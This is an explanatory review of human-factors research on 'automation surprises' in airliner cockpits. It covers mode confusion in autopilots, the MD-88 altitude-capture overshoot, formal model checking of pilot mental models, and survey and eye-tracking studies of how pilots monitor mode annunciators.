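# Coordination surprises between people and automation, and how feedback about future activity reduces them

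## Supervising automation that acts on its own

Pilots of modern airliners spend much of each flight supervising automation that flies the aircraft for them. This usually works well, but occasionally the automation does something the pilots did not expect or fails to do something they were counting on. Specialists in human factors, the study of how people work with equipment, have spent more than forty years working out why.

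Rushby, Crow and Palmer (1999), in *An Automated Method To Detect Potential Mode Confusions*, analysed one of five altitude deviations in a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew realistic two-hour missions in a flight simulator. Air traffic control cleared a crew to climb to 5,000 feet and stay there. The captain set 5,000 feet on the autopilot's control panel, which should have made the aircraft level off automatically, but it climbed past that altitude. "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm," the captain said, and pressed the button that holds altitude. The aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet with a voice warning sounding.

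Such an event is a coordination surprise, in which the automation's action or inaction contradicts what its supervisor expected. The term in the aviation literature is "automation surprise". Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, use it for situations in which actions "taken (or not taken)" by the automatic flight system surprise the crew.

People have long disputed whether to blame accidents on human error or on too much automation. A 1997 Airbus presentation, quoted by Woods and Sarter, blamed "clear misuse of automation" for crashes of "trouble free aircraft" and complained about specialists who objected to automation as such. Woods and Sarter rejected the choice between the two explanations, and the word "coordination" reflects their view. Their simplest counterexample is the mode error, in which a person makes an input that would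 be right in one configuration of the machine when it is actually in another. This error requires both a person who has lost track of the configuration and a machine in which the same input has different effects at different times.

### From flying to supervising

When a pilot flying by hand pulls back on the controls, the nose rises at once, and if it rises too far, the pilot sees this and eases off. A supervisor, who may be a pilot, a driver or the user of a software agent, controls a process indirectly by setting goals for automation, watching it and intervening when needed. Earl Wiener, in *Human Factors of the High Technology Cockpit*, described how pilots had come to do less physical work and more planning, monitoring and choosing between alternatives.

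A long time can also pass between an instruction and its effect. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, describe a Boeing 737 crew who had programmed an automatic descent. Earlier in the flight, air traffic control had told them to level off at 29,000 feet instead of the planned 31,000, and nobody had corrected the cruise altitude in the computer. The omission caused no problem until the aircraft reached the point where the descent should have begun and stayed level. By the time the pilots started down, the speed had fallen from 280 to 190 knots. The computer then used a descent rate of 6,000 feet a minute to get back to its planned path, which triggered an air traffic control alert.

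Delay matters more when a machine can change its activity without a command. Early automation mostly changed only on command. The systems that Sarter and Woods studied also changed when the aircraft reached a programmed target, or when a built-in protection acted to keep it out of an unsafe state.

Autonomy is the degree to which a machine starts or changes activities without an immediately preceding human instruction, whereas authority is the power people have given it to control a process, including any power to override them. Airliner automation has a good deal of both. *Automated Flight Control*, a handbook chapter from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, describes simpler equipment that has much of one and little of the other. A basic autopilot in heading mode will fly the selected heading until the fuel runs out. If the pilot asks for a faster climb than the engine can sustain, it will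 keep raising the nose until the wing stalls. It has enough authority to crash the aircraft but almost no autonomy. An altitude alerter has more autonomy than authority, because it sounds by itself as the aircraft nears or leaves the selected altitude but cannot move any control.

In *Human-centred automation for ATM*, Dekker recalls the NASA researcher Charles Billings objecting that nobody can hold air traffic controllers responsible for something they don't have full authority over.

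### The equipment in an airliner

The autopilot uses motors called servos to move the aircraft's control surfaces and reach or hold a target, such as a heading or an altitude. The autothrottle controls engine thrust in an equivalent way. The flight management computer directs both. Pilots type a route and a vertical profile into it before or during the flight, and it can then steer the aircraft through a long sequence of targets with no further input.

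For quicker changes, such as a new heading from air traffic control, pilots use the mode selection panel, which many manuals call the mode control panel. It has knobs for setting a heading, altitude, speed or rate of climb, and buttons for choosing how the automation achieves them. The resulting modes appear on the mode annunciator, a row of short text codes usually at the top of each pilot's main flight display.

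A mode is a configuration of the automation that determines what it controls, toward what target, and how it interprets inputs. The reference article *Flight Mode Annunciator (FMA)* describes two ways to descend. In one, the pilot selects a speed with the engines at idle, and the autopilot holds that speed by raising or lowering the nose, which determines the rate of descent. In the other, the pilot selects a rate of descent, such as 1,000 feet a minute, and the autothrottle holds the speed with thrust. Even when the selected speed is the same in both modes, a pilot who is wrong about the mode will be wrong about how fast the aircraft is descending.

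Automation can also change modes based on its own logic or sensor readings, without a direct command from the supervisor. This is called an indirect mode change. On the 737-300, too steep a climb or descent could push the airspeed outside its permitted range. The autopilot would then drop the selected vertical speed and switch to another mode, and the rate of climb or descent could change sharply. Sarter and Woods received 28 reports from pilots about uncommanded changes, most often this one.

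### Armed and active modes

An active mode is controlling the aircraft now, while an armed mode will take over when a set condition is met. A climb to an assigned altitude normally uses both.

Suppose air traffic control assigns 7,000 feet. In the procedure the FAA describes, the pilot sets that altitude and a climb rate of 500 feet a minute, then engages vertical speed mode and arms altitude mode. A typical annunciator shows the active vertical speed mode in green and the armed altitude mode in white. As the aircraft nears 7,000 feet, the automation enters a brief capture phase that gradually levels it off. Altitude hold then becomes active and its label turns green. Arming the mode is useful because the pilot does not have to remember to level off.

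Garmin's *Selected Altitude Capture Mode (ALTS)* (2026) describes one current system, in which the autopilot switches to altitude hold 50 feet from the selected altitude and the altitude hold label flashes green for ten seconds. If the pilot changes the selected altitude during the capture, the autopilot goes back to holding the aircraft's pitch and arms capture for the new altitude.

The capture phase is the weak spot. The FAA warns that a pilot's change during those few moments usually cancels the capture and lets the aircraft carry on past its altitude. This is what happened in the simulator, and the timing that Rushby and colleagues give is worth following closely:

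1. Setting 5,000 feet armed the altitude capture, and the aircraft climbed at a fixed rate.
2. At 4,000 feet the captain switched to climbing at a fixed airspeed. The capture stayed armed.
3. Three seconds later the autopilot began the capture by itself. The armed label disappeared and the label for the active mode changed.
4. A tenth of a second after that, the captain turned the wheel that sets the rate of climb to about 4,000 feet a minute.

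Earlier in the climb, turning the wheel would not have changed the armed altitude. Turning it during the capture returned the autopilot to vertical speed mode with nothing armed, so it would no longer stop the climb at that altitude. The captain's diagnosis was therefore wrong, because the capture mode had armed and engaged correctly before the captain's own input cancelled it.

### Seeing and redirecting what the machine does

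No one can read a changed label and stop a hand movement in a tenth of a second. But the crew then had perhaps fifteen seconds before the aircraft reached 5,000 feet. Throughout that time, the evidence they needed was on the annunciator, which showed a vertical speed code and a blank where the armed altitude had been.

Researchers call this situation data availability without observability. Data availability means only that the data are present somewhere in some form. Observability is how easily a person can tell from the data what the automation is doing and will do. Woods and Sarter propose a demanding test of observability, whether the displays help people notice more than they were specifically looking for or expecting. They cite the mode annunciator as an example of very low observability. One pilot told them that "changes can always sneak in unless you stare at it."

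A visible mode label is hard to use because the codes are small, and pilots must know when to look and how the modes interact to understand them. Sometimes the format is also poor. Sarter and Woods describe an aircraft in which pilots entered either a vertical speed or a descent angle in the same window, depending on its mode. "Two thousand five hundred feet" and "two-point-five degrees" looked almost the same on the display, though they are hard to confuse when spoken aloud.

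The standard remedy is disciplined checking. The FAA tells pilots to check the annunciator after every command and keep it in their regular scan of the instruments. The advice is sound, but checking after a command works best for changes the pilot has just made. Indirect changes happen without a button press that would prompt the pilot to look. Woods and Sarter concluded that simply telling pilots to watch the labels more closely is generally ineffective.

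The annunciator also gives little feedback about future activity, meaning information on what the automation will do next, when, and under which conditions that would change. An armed label shows the next mode but not when the change will come, and in the simulator it gave no warning that turning one wheel would cancel the level-off. A plan preview provides more of this feedback by displaying a machine's planned steps before it takes them. Airliners already had a version of this for the route, since pilots could check a modified flight plan on the map display.

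Another gap in observability arises when the automation is barely keeping up. In silent compensation, the automation corrects a growing disturbance without showing the supervisor that its corrections are increasing. If ice builds up unevenly on the wings, an autopilot can counter the imbalance for some time while the flight looks normal. When the autopilot nears its limits, the crew may take over late and unprepared. The data may again be available, since the FAA notes that most autopilots have an indicator of how much servo travel or trim they are using. This can give an early sign of icing if the pilot looks at it and knows what it implies.

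Seeing a problem helps little if a person cannot act on it, so *How to make automated systems team players* (Christoffersen and Woods, 2002) pairs observability with directability, which is how easily a person can change what the automation is doing without switching it off. A crew in the 737 survey lacked directability on final approach, when air traffic control suddenly asked them to hold their altitude and turn left by 90 degrees. They tried the altitude hold and heading modes, but neither would replace the active approach mode, so they eventually turned off all the automatic flight systems. They regained control of the aircraft but lost all automatic help at low altitude and under time pressure, when they could have used it.

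### Where the research came from

In *Flight-Deck Automation* (1980), Wiener and Curry observed that microprocessors had made it feasible to automate many of a pilot's tasks. They wrote that the question was now whether a function should be automated, rather than whether it could be. They doubted that automating more functions always made the whole system safer.

*Human factors of advanced technology (glass cockpit) transport aircraft* (Wiener, 1989) reports a three-year study of pilots at two US airlines who flew the Boeing 757, an early "glass cockpit" aircraft with computer screens in place of many dials. The pilots were generally enthusiastic, but less sure how automation affected their workload, their errors and their ability to manage the flight. Roughly 55% of those with more than a year on the aircraft agreed that its automation still did things that surprised them, and about 20%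 said there were modes or features they did not understand.

Wiener summed up the problem in the three questions he said were most common on automated flight decks: "What is it doing?", "Why is it doing that?" and "What will it do next?" Sarter and Woods added a fourth, "How in the world did we get into that mode?" Pilot training uses different questions. The Flight Safety Foundation wants pilots to be able to say at any time what they told the aircraft to do, whether it is doing it, and what they planned for it to do next. These questions work as long as the pilot planned everything the aircraft does next, but Wiener's also cover changes that nobody in the cockpit asked for.

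Nadine Sarter and David Woods, at Ohio State University, wanted to learn what the surprises were. They asked 737-300 pilots at one airline whether they agreed with Wiener's two statements, and requested detailed accounts of actual incidents. Among pilots new to glass cockpits, 72% agreed that the automation still surprised them, compared with 42% of the small group who had flown such an aircraft before. Only 135 of the 887 pilots they approached replied, and pilots with an incident to report were probably more likely to answer, so the accounts are better evidence of what goes wrong than of how often. Sarter and Woods then observed pilots in training and ran a simulator experiment.

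Billings (1996), in *Human-Centered Aviation Automation*, linked many incidents and a few serious accidents to automation that was complex, autonomous, tightly coupled and opaque, or that gave its operators inadequate feedback. Two years later Woods and Sarter turned the accumulated findings into advice for designers, including the claim that a machine with more autonomy and authority must also be more observable. They noted that simulator studies exposed coordination problems directly. In airline service, they wrote, the same problems appeared occasionally and were mostly harmless, but contributed significantly to a small number of near misses and accidents.

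## How a surprise develops

Most coordination surprises follow the same sequence. Something changes what the automation will do, but the crew keeps expecting the old behaviour, and for a while nobody notices the difference. The later someone notices, the less time the crew has to recover.

A captain's report published by the Flight Safety Foundation (2008) describes the whole sequence. After a DC-9 had levelled off at about 34,000 feet, the first officer cleaned the throttles and the autopilot panel with a wet wipe and accidentally switched the autopilot from altitude hold to a climb. The crew did not immediately notice the slow climb because of continuous light turbulence. At 34,250 feet the altitude alerter went off, and the first officer disconnected the autopilot and descended. The captain estimated the deviation at about 300 feet.

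### What sets it off

The wipe was an unintended input. Other surprises start with an indirect mode change, or with a deliberate input that doesn't do what the pilot wanted, as in a mode error.

In *A Formal Methods Approach to the Analysis of Mode Confusion*, Butler, Miller and colleagues count a mode change as indirect only when it happens without crew input. They found such a change in a simplified but realistic guidance system for a business jet. When the aircraft flew too fast while the flight director, which displays steering cues to the pilot, was off, the system turned it on and activated two new modes, one for roll and one for pitch.

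Woods and Sarter use the term more broadly, to include changes that result from how the machine interprets a pilot's input. Their usage also covers the altitude deviation in the simulator, where the captain's turn of the wheel cancelled the level-off.

Indirect changes usually have a sensible purpose. Victor Riley, a human factors consultant, described one in the trade magazine Aviation Today. When some autopilots lose the radio signal that guides them down to the runway, they switch from approach mode to vertical speed mode and keep the same rate of descent. This keeps the aircraft in the right position to pick up the signal again. If the signal does not return and the crew does not step in, the aircraft may keep descending until it hits the ground.

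### Why the gap goes unnoticed

In Riley's example, the aircraft descends at the same rate before and after the change, so a pilot who believes approach mode is still active will see and feel what they expect. This is common early in a surprise because the old and new plans often call for the same behaviour for a while. Until the plans diverge, only the displays can show that the plan has changed.

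Olson (2000), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, points out that a navigation entry made before the aircraft leaves the gate may have no effect until many hours into the flight. He adds that people are relatively poor monitors and often miss critical events, especially after delegating a task to automation.

Woods and Sarter found that crews usually noticed their misunderstanding from the aircraft's unexpected behavior rather than from the displays. For example, the aircraft might fly past the point where it should have started down, or climb through its target altitude. A changed code on the mode annunciator is easy to miss, but pilots are waiting for the aircraft to level off, so they are more likely to notice when it doesn't.

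This kind of detection comes late. By the time the aircraft misses its altitude, the error is already growing, whereas a pilot who reads the changed label can correct the problem before it has any effect. The danger of a delay depends on how much room there is. Flying a few hundred feet too high is usually harmless in empty sky, but the same error may be dangerous near the ground, and Woods and Sarter note that in some accidents the misunderstanding lasted too long for the crew to recover.

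Recovery also takes effort when the crew is already busy. Woods and Sarter describe an "escalation principle": the more trouble there is in the process, the more monitoring, communication and thinking people must do to cope with it. Automation that is awkward to redirect adds to this work. The DC-9 crew avoided the extra work by disconnecting the autopilot.

### The missed altitude, moment by moment

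Everett Palmer of NASA reported the simulator case in a 1995 paper, "Oops, it didn't arm." Rushby (2002) used the case in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* to compare the logic of the MD-88 autopilot with what a pilot might reasonably believe. The crew had just abandoned a landing approach and levelled at 2,100 feet when air traffic control cleared them to climb to 5,000 feet.

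| Moment | Trigger | Active vertical mode | Altitude capture armed? | Pilot's likely belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving 2,100 feet | Captain sets 5,000 feet and a climb of about 2,000 feet a minute | Vertical speed | Yes | The climb will stop at 5,000 feet |
| Passing 4,000 feet | Captain presses the airspeed button | Airspeed | Yes | The climb will stop at 5,000 feet |
| 3 seconds later | Aircraft comes near enough to the target | Altitude capture | No | The climb will stop at 5,000 feet |
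| 0.1 seconds later | Captain sets about 4,000 feet a minute | Vertical speed | No | The climb will be faster but will still stop at 5,000 feet |
| Passing 5,000 feet | Aircraft does not level off | Vertical speed | No | The capture never armed |
| Just afterwards | Captain presses altitude hold | Altitude hold | No | The aircraft will now level off |

Only the belief at 5,000 feet comes from something the captain said. The other beliefs follow from a simple rule that Rushby thinks a pilot could plausibly hold: once armed, the capture stays armed until the aircraft reaches the selected altitude or the pilot disarms it.

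When the captain turned the wheel, the automation began to behave differently from what the captain expected. A normal capture would have begun to flatten the climb, but the captain had just asked for a faster climb, so a steep one probably looked right.

At 4,000 feet a minute, an aircraft climbs about 67 feet each second, so noticing three seconds late adds 200 feet to the overshoot, and noticing five seconds late adds about 333 feet. The total overshoot in the simulator was about 500 feet. Because the aircraft gained some of that height while levelling off, the captain must have reacted in less than 7.5 seconds, the time it takes to climb 500 feet at the full rate. Turning the wheel had cancelled the level-off and also doubled the rate of climb from 2,000 feet a minute, so each second of delay added about 67 feet instead of 33.

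The captain recovered without knowing the cause, since altitude hold would have stopped the climb whatever the cause. But a pilot who wrongly thinks the capture failed to arm might check on a later flight that it has armed, see the correct label, and then cancel the capture in the same way.

### Three conditions that make surprises likely

Woods and Sarter conclude that the potential for surprises is greatest when three conditions converge:

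1. The automation acts without an immediately preceding instruction from a person.
2. The person's mental model, meaning their understanding of how the machine works, has gaps.
3. Feedback about what the machine is doing and will do is weak.

The simulator case meets all three conditions. The autopilot started the capture by itself. A pilot using Rushby's simple rule would not know that starting the capture also disarmed it. The only warning was the armed label going blank.

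A surprise does not require all of these conditions. The DC-9's autopilot did not act on its own, and nothing in the captain's report suggests that the crew misunderstood altitude hold. The conditions are best read as a guide to where surprises are likely.

There is good evidence that pilots' mental models have gaps. In *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe asked airline pilots to explain surprising events in which the automation had worked properly. They analysed 178 questionnaires, though each pilot saw only some of the five scenarios. In one scenario, which was close to the MD-88 case, an aircraft is beginning to capture an altitude when air traffic control assigns a new one below the aircraft's current height. The pilot enters the new altitude, but the aircraft keeps climbing without levelling off. Of the 89 pilots who saw this scenario,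 49% gave only sound explanations, 42% gave no sound explanation, and the rest gave a mixture of sound and unsound ones.

Pilots explained the automation's behavior much better when the problem was one they knew from flying by hand. In another scenario, the aircraft turned too late to line up with the runway and flew through the correct course. 83% of pilots gave only sound explanations, probably because a human pilot approaching at the same angle and speed could overshoot too. Altitude capture has no equivalent in manual flight. The height at which it begins also varies with the aircraft's speed and rate of climb, so pilots cannot learn a single fixed height.

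The worst result, 21%, was for a programmed descent that missed its altitude restrictions. Pilots could explain the missed restrictions only if they knew about calculations that the flight management computer does not show them.

Neither flight experience nor the source of a pilot's automation training predicted performance. This may be partly because some of the automation's rules are apparent only in some situations. For example, a late change of runway can leave a gap in the programmed route, and the aircraft may then continue on its last heading. The problem does not occur if the pilot makes the same change before a point that both approaches share. A pilot could therefore make many successful runway changes without learning why one failed.

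These results come from a written test, and the pilots were not necessarily flying the types of aircraft described. They could also have done worse in the air. Olson says that "inert knowledge", which a person has learned but fails to retrieve when it is needed, is a frequent problem with automation, especially for tasks that pilots rarely perform.

Pilots also have many rules to learn. Riley reported that researchers from NASA, Honeywell and the University of Colorado had counted 289 rules governing changes between vertical modes in the McDonnell Douglas MD-11. The pilots' training material documented fewer than half of them. The researchers also found that many modes had similar-looking labels but could produce very different flight paths.

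The count shows that some gaps exist before a pilot has forgotten anything. It does not show how often each rule applies or how many of the missing ones could cause trouble, and no pilot could be expected to fly by reciting 289 rules. Much of the reported trouble also involves vertical modes. *Detecting Mode Confusion Through Formal Modeling and Analysis* (Miller and Potts, 1999) cites an MIT study of 184 incidents in NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System that involved problems with mode awareness, in which 74% of the errors concerned vertical navigation.

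### Searching a design for surprises

If a surprise comes from a mismatch between a machine and someone's model of it, designers can look for mismatches before anyone flies the aircraft. They can do this systematically with formal methods, which use logic and mathematics to analyse a design.

Rushby represented both the autopilot and the pilot's understanding as state machines. A state machine is a list of the conditions a system can be in and the events that move it from one to another. His model of the pilot tracks only whether the pilot expects the aircraft to stop at the selected altitude. His model of the autopilot tracks which of four vertical modes is active and whether the capture is armed. The models agree as long as this statement holds:

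**Pilot expects a level-off = capture is armed OR altitude capture mode is active**

A program called Murφ then tries the possible events in different orders until the statement fails or there are no new combinations left to check. In this case it failed after three events:

1. The pilot arms the capture. Both sides of the statement are true.
2. The aircraft nears the selected altitude. The capture is no longer armed, but altitude capture mode is active, so both sides are still true.
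3. The pilot selects vertical speed. The pilot still expects a level-off, but the right-hand side is now false.

This is the surprise from the simulator. The search took 0.24 seconds on an ordinary computer of the time. Rushby only had to model whether the aircraft was near its target altitude, not its exact altitude or the physics of the climb. He argues that searching all of a simplified model generally finds more problems than testing part of the real system, as test pilots do.

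The method was also useful for checking repairs. Nancy Leveson and Palmer had examined the same autopilot logic by hand and suggested keeping the capture armed until the aircraft was actually holding its altitude. When Rushby made that change in his model, the search found a new surprise, in which pressing altitude hold during the climb disarmed a capture that the pilot expected to stay armed. He fixed that and found that if the pilot tried to cancel the capture by pressing the capture button again during the capture phase, the aircraft would still level off. The two models agreed in every case only after he made the button inactive during that phase.

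Rushby then modelled a forgetful pilot, whose belief about the capture could flip at any time. The repaired design produced no surprises from the pilot's actions if a light always showed whether the capture was armed and the pilot checked it before every action. This supports better feedback, but it assumes the pilot never misses a check, and real pilots sometimes do.

Butler and colleagues worked from the opposite direction. They started with a statement they expected to be false, that no mode ever changes without crew input, and tried to prove it with software. The parts the software could not prove described the situations in which the statement was false, including the overspeed case. Leveson and her colleagues had listed six features that often cause mode confusion:

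- displays or inputs that are easy to misinterpret
- inconsistent behaviour
- indirect mode changes
- limits on the operator's authority
- unintended side effects
- poor feedback

Butler and colleagues hoped to define such features precisely enough to search for them automatically, but had done so for only some of them.

The weak point of Rushby's approach is its model of the person. He had no direct access to what any pilot believed, and he did not know whether his simplified autopilot matched the real one. His method also leaves out problems of attention and of recalling the right knowledge in time. Gelman, Feigh and Rushby (2013), in *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation*, combined this kind of search with simulation to use the strengths of both. But Wang and Pinto (2023), in *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems*, judged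 modelling people considerably harder than modelling the machine or its surroundings. A search that finds no mismatch therefore shows only that the design agrees with one assumed way of understanding it.

### How often airline pilots are surprised

Simulator cases and incident reports provide little information about ordinary flights. In *Automation surprise*, De Boer and Hurts used a survey of 200 Dutch airline pilots to estimate that automation surprises a pilot about three times a year on average, rarely with serious consequences.

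De Boer and Dekker (2017) used the same survey in *Models of Automation Surprise* to compare two explanations. The pilots had a median of 7,500 flying hours, and 180 of them described their most recent surprise. In 90% of these events the aircraft did not enter an undesired state, and only one event led to damage. If one surprise in ten has a more serious effect, a pilot who has three surprises a year would have a more serious one roughly every three years, which matches the paper's estimate for events serious enough to report.

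One explanation, from Parasuraman and Manzey, is that people trust automation too much and stop monitoring it properly. De Boer and Dekker took this to predict that a surprise would sharply reduce trust, that an alarm or a colleague would often reveal the problem, and that pilots would blame excessive trust or poor awareness of the situation. The other explanation, from Rankin, Woltjer and Field, is that people interpret what they see through their current understanding and revise that understanding only when the mismatch becomes too large. This predicts that trust may survive, that pilots will often notice the mismatch themselves, and that the main cause will be a lack of knowledge about the automation in that situation.

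De Boer and Dekker concluded that the answers fitted the second explanation. Trust had not changed for 59% of the pilots, and only 9% reported a large drop. Of the 176 who said how the surprise was discovered, 89% had noticed it themselves, 7% were alerted by a warning system, and 5% by the other pilot.

The evidence on causes is less convincing. Pilots most often blamed a system malfunction, which they gave as the cause of 63% of events. De Boer and Dekker counted this answer as a lack of understanding, because aircraft systems are very reliable and real malfunctions should be rare. This is a reasonable guess, but it is not what the pilots said, and nobody checked the individual events.

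The paper also lists excessive trust as a cause in 38 cases, which is 12% of the 315 reasons pilots gave and 21% of the 180 events. Lack of knowledge about the aircraft's systems was a cause in 19%, apparently of events, so the two causes were about equally common. When pilots rated the causes of surprises in general, lack of knowledge scored only slightly higher than excessive trust, at 3.1 against 2.9 on a six-point scale.

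The survey also relied on volunteers' memories, and pilots could report only surprises that someone eventually noticed. It supports the view that surprises are a normal part of flying automated aircraft and that pilots usually recover in time. It is weaker evidence that gaps in knowledge matter more than excessive trust. Both could easily contribute to the same surprise, because a pilot who trusts the automation has less reason to check their understanding of it.

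One pilot's account also suggests that understanding the automation's behavior does not always prevent surprise. When the pilot programmed a new approach while already flying one, the aircraft could turn back towards the start of the approach. "It is clear why it happens," the pilot wrote, "but a fraction of a second you are still surprised."

The answers do not show whether crews usually notice a surprise from the aircraft's behavior or from a display. A pilot who saw a changed label and one who felt the aircraft fail to level off would both have said that they noticed the surprise themselves.

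## What pilots missed in simulators

Unlike the Dutch survey, simulator studies can reveal automation changes that pilots never noticed. Researchers can trigger a change at a chosen moment and record who reacts. With an eye tracker, they can also check who looked.

### Twenty pilots in a 737 trainer

After surveying 737-300 pilots, Sarter and Woods built the problems they had collected into one simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco, in an experiment published in 1994. Twenty airline pilots each flew the hour-long route in a trainer that had the real cockpit instruments but did not move. Fourteen had flown the 737-300 in airline service and averaged about 1,000 hours in glass cockpits. The other six were finishing their training on the aircraft. An instructor acted as both the second pilot and air traffic control, while an observer introduced failures and took notes. The researchers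 tested the pilots with events they had to handle and with questions asked during quiet parts of the flight.

Fewer than six pilots had any trouble with routine tasks such as changing the route or setting up a holding pattern. Pilots had difficulty with unusual situations and with predicting what the automation would do.

Just before takeoff, the researchers asked the pilots how they would abort the takeoff at 40 knots with the autothrottle on. Below 64 knots, this autothrottle drives the engines to takeoff thrust and will push the throttles forward again if the pilot pulls them back, so the pilot has to disconnect it. Sixteen of the 20 pilots didn't mention disconnecting it. Three of them realised their mistake when the researchers asked about the autothrottle directly, and two others said they would hold the throttles back "just in case". One of the four who answered correctly thought disconnecting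 the autothrottle was simply standard procedure.

Predictions were also poor. Only five pilots named both of the most important mode labels they should expect during the takeoff roll, and only one predicted the full sequence. Five knew the height at which they could use the go-around mode, which makes the aircraft climb away from an abandoned landing. When the researchers asked how to leave approach mode after it had locked on to the runway's radio signals, three pilots knew all three methods and seven knew none. Another seven suggested some methods that would work and some that would not. The crew who turned off all their automatic flight systems on final approach had the same problem leaving approach mode.

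At about 3,000 feet on the final descent, the observer removed the glideslope, the radio signal that gives the correct descent path. The glideslope indicator and the steering bars disappeared from the main flight display. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking directly at the display. Sarter and Woods did not measure the delays precisely, but they concluded that removing an indication may be a poor way to show that something is wrong.

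Experience reduced some errors. Five of the six trainees forgot at least once to engage a mode after entering new targets for it, compared with two of the 14 experienced pilots. But the two groups differed clearly on only three tasks in the scenario. Five of the experienced pilots and three of the trainees engaged approach mode without first lowering the selected altitude, and were surprised when the aircraft did not descend. Sarter and Woods suggested that weak feedback also makes it harder to learn from experience, because pilots who cannot see why the automation did something cannot correct a wrong idea of how it works.

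Much of this experiment tested what pilots knew, which only partly determines what they would do. A pilot with a hand on the throttles during a real aborted takeoff might feel them moving forward and disconnect the autothrottle. Sarter and Woods doubted that pilots who did not understand the system would respond in time, but they could not test this by asking questions.

### Wrong inputs and missed changes

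Olson divides errors with automation into two kinds. An error of commission is an incorrect control action, such as the captain's turn of the wheel that cancelled the level-off at 5,000 feet. An error of omission is a failure to act when the situation requires it. Seconds later, the same captain made one by not noticing that the altitude capture was no longer armed. The pilots who overlooked the missing glideslope also made an error of omission, though they had done nothing wrong beforehand.

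According to Olson, errors of commission have decreased and errors of omission have increased as automation has taken over direct control of the aircraft. He gives no figures, but a pilot flying by hand makes inputs all the time, and any of them could be wrong. A pilot supervising automation makes far fewer inputs, so there are fewer chances to make a wrong one. However, the supervisor has to notice and judge each change the automation makes by itself, and the change stands unless the supervisor corrects it.

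Automation has also changed how pilots monitor. They now tend to check particular indications to confirm that the system is doing what they expect, instead of scanning all the instruments. This saves effort, but it makes unexpected side effects easy to miss. In some flight management computers, for example, choosing a different runway deletes the altitude restrictions programmed for the old one. A pilot who has entered the change correctly has no reason to check whether the restrictions are still there. In one simulator study that Olson cites, nearly 25% of the pilots who did open the page with the information they needed still missed an error, because the page was full of similar-looking numbers.

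After their work with the 737 trainer, Sarter and Woods studied the Airbus A320 in a full-mission simulator. *Team play with a powerful and independent agent* (Sarter and Woods, 2000) defines mode awareness as knowing and understanding both the current and the future behaviour of the automation. By this definition, a pilot can read every label correctly and still lack mode awareness. As in their earlier work, Sarter and Woods do not treat a lack of mode awareness as only a pilot problem.

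### How often pilots look at the mode annunciator

Eye trackers record where a person looks and for how long. *Flight Crew Visual Scanning Techniques on Transport Category Aircraft* (Sarter, 2024), a review for the FAA, covers 20 eye-tracking studies, five of which measured how pilots monitored the automation.

Pilots mostly watched what the aircraft was doing. In a 2007 study by Sarter, Randall Mumaw and Christopher Wickens, 20 Boeing 747-400 pilots spent an average of 2.5% of their time looking at the mode annunciator. Huettig and colleagues had found 4.7% in an Airbus A340 simulator, where they tracked only the pilot who was flying. The 747 pilots looked at the annunciator for about 0.4 seconds at a time, compared with 0.6 seconds for the rest of the main flight display.

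Pilots glanced at the annunciator often, despite these low percentages. In an hour-long flight, 2.5% is 90 seconds, or about 225 glances of 0.4 seconds each, which averages one every 16 seconds. Total viewing time therefore matters less than whether pilots looked after a change and what they understood from the glance.

Sarter describes an experiment by Diez and colleagues, who interrupted five Boeing 777 pilots six times during simulated flights and asked what the instruments had shown. The pilots remembered altitude, airspeed and position quite accurately. They could often say that some automatic mode was engaged, but not which one.

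The time pilots spend looking at the annunciator also varies with the task. Dill and Young studied ten airline crews flying approaches in a NASA simulator, with complications such as equipment failures and unexpected clearances. At least one pilot was looking at the annunciator about 12% of the time. The pilot flying looked at it once every 9.5 seconds, and the pilot monitoring once every 4.1 seconds. The 12% figure is higher partly because it combines two people, and pilots probably also have more reason to check during approaches.

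Björklund and colleagues measured whether pilots looked at the mode label after it changed. Twelve professional pilots flew from Amsterdam to London in a simulator with Boeing 737NG displays. Over 12 flights there were 418 mode changes, of which pilots caused 247 and the automation caused 171. Pilots looked at the new label within 10 seconds after 47% of the changes and between 10 and 20 seconds after another 13%. They never checked the label after the other 40%.

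Björklund and colleagues found no significant difference between how often pilots missed automatic changes and how often they missed changes they had made themselves by pressing a button. Pilots were apparently skipping the check that the FAA tells them to make after each of their own commands.

The pilot flying checked 56% of changes and the other pilot checked 65%, so at most 35% of changes can have been missed by both. The 40% therefore cannot be the share that both pilots missed. If the two had checked independently of each other, they would both have missed only about 15% of changes.

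But two pilots may not monitor their instruments independently. Jarvis, in *Concurrent pilot instrument monitoring in the automated multi-crew airline cockpit*, compared 737 crews flying by hand and with the autopilot on. In manual flight, the pilot flying looked at the attitude indicator, which shows whether the aircraft is level, for an average of 213 seconds, and the other pilot looked at it for 59. With the autopilot on, these figures fell to 48 and 40, and both pilots looked more at the navigation instrument, for 53 and 51 seconds. Jarvis suggests that both pilots can therefore miss the same things, when each should be catching what the other misses.

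Boeing researchers reported a similar rate for changes that the display highlights. On Boeing aircraft, a green box appears briefly around a new mode label to draw pilots' attention. *Autoflight Audit* (Rosenkrans, 2008) quotes a 2004 paper by Boeing's Daniel Boorman and Mumaw, which said that 30–40% of these changes went undetected.

The figure is hard to interpret without knowing who the pilots were or how Boeing decided that a pilot had detected a change. Mumaw also worked on the 747 study, which collected its data before 2004, so the figure may come partly from the same flights. The figure roughly agrees with Björklund and colleagues' result, but they measured something different, the number of labels that pilots did not look at.

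### Looking without noticing

In *What's it doing now?* (Mumaw, 2000), ten captains and ten first officers from two US airlines each flew for an hour in a simulator from San Francisco to Los Angeles, with an experimenter as the second pilot. All of them flew only the 747-400 in their jobs. The researchers tracked the pilots' eye movements, recorded their actions, and tested their understanding of the automation afterwards.

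Three times during the flight, the researchers made the annunciator show a mode that did not belong in that situation. Each time, 10 to 12 pilots looked at the annunciator. Only one pilot noticed anything wrong, on one of the three occasions.

In another event, air traffic control changed the cruise altitude. When the pilot entered the new altitude, the automation switched from the path version of its vertical navigation mode ("VNAV PTH") to the altitude version ("VNAV ALT"). The path version starts the programmed descent automatically, but the altitude version keeps the aircraft level past the point where the descent should start unless the pilot takes another step. The display showed the new label, but only its last three letters had changed.

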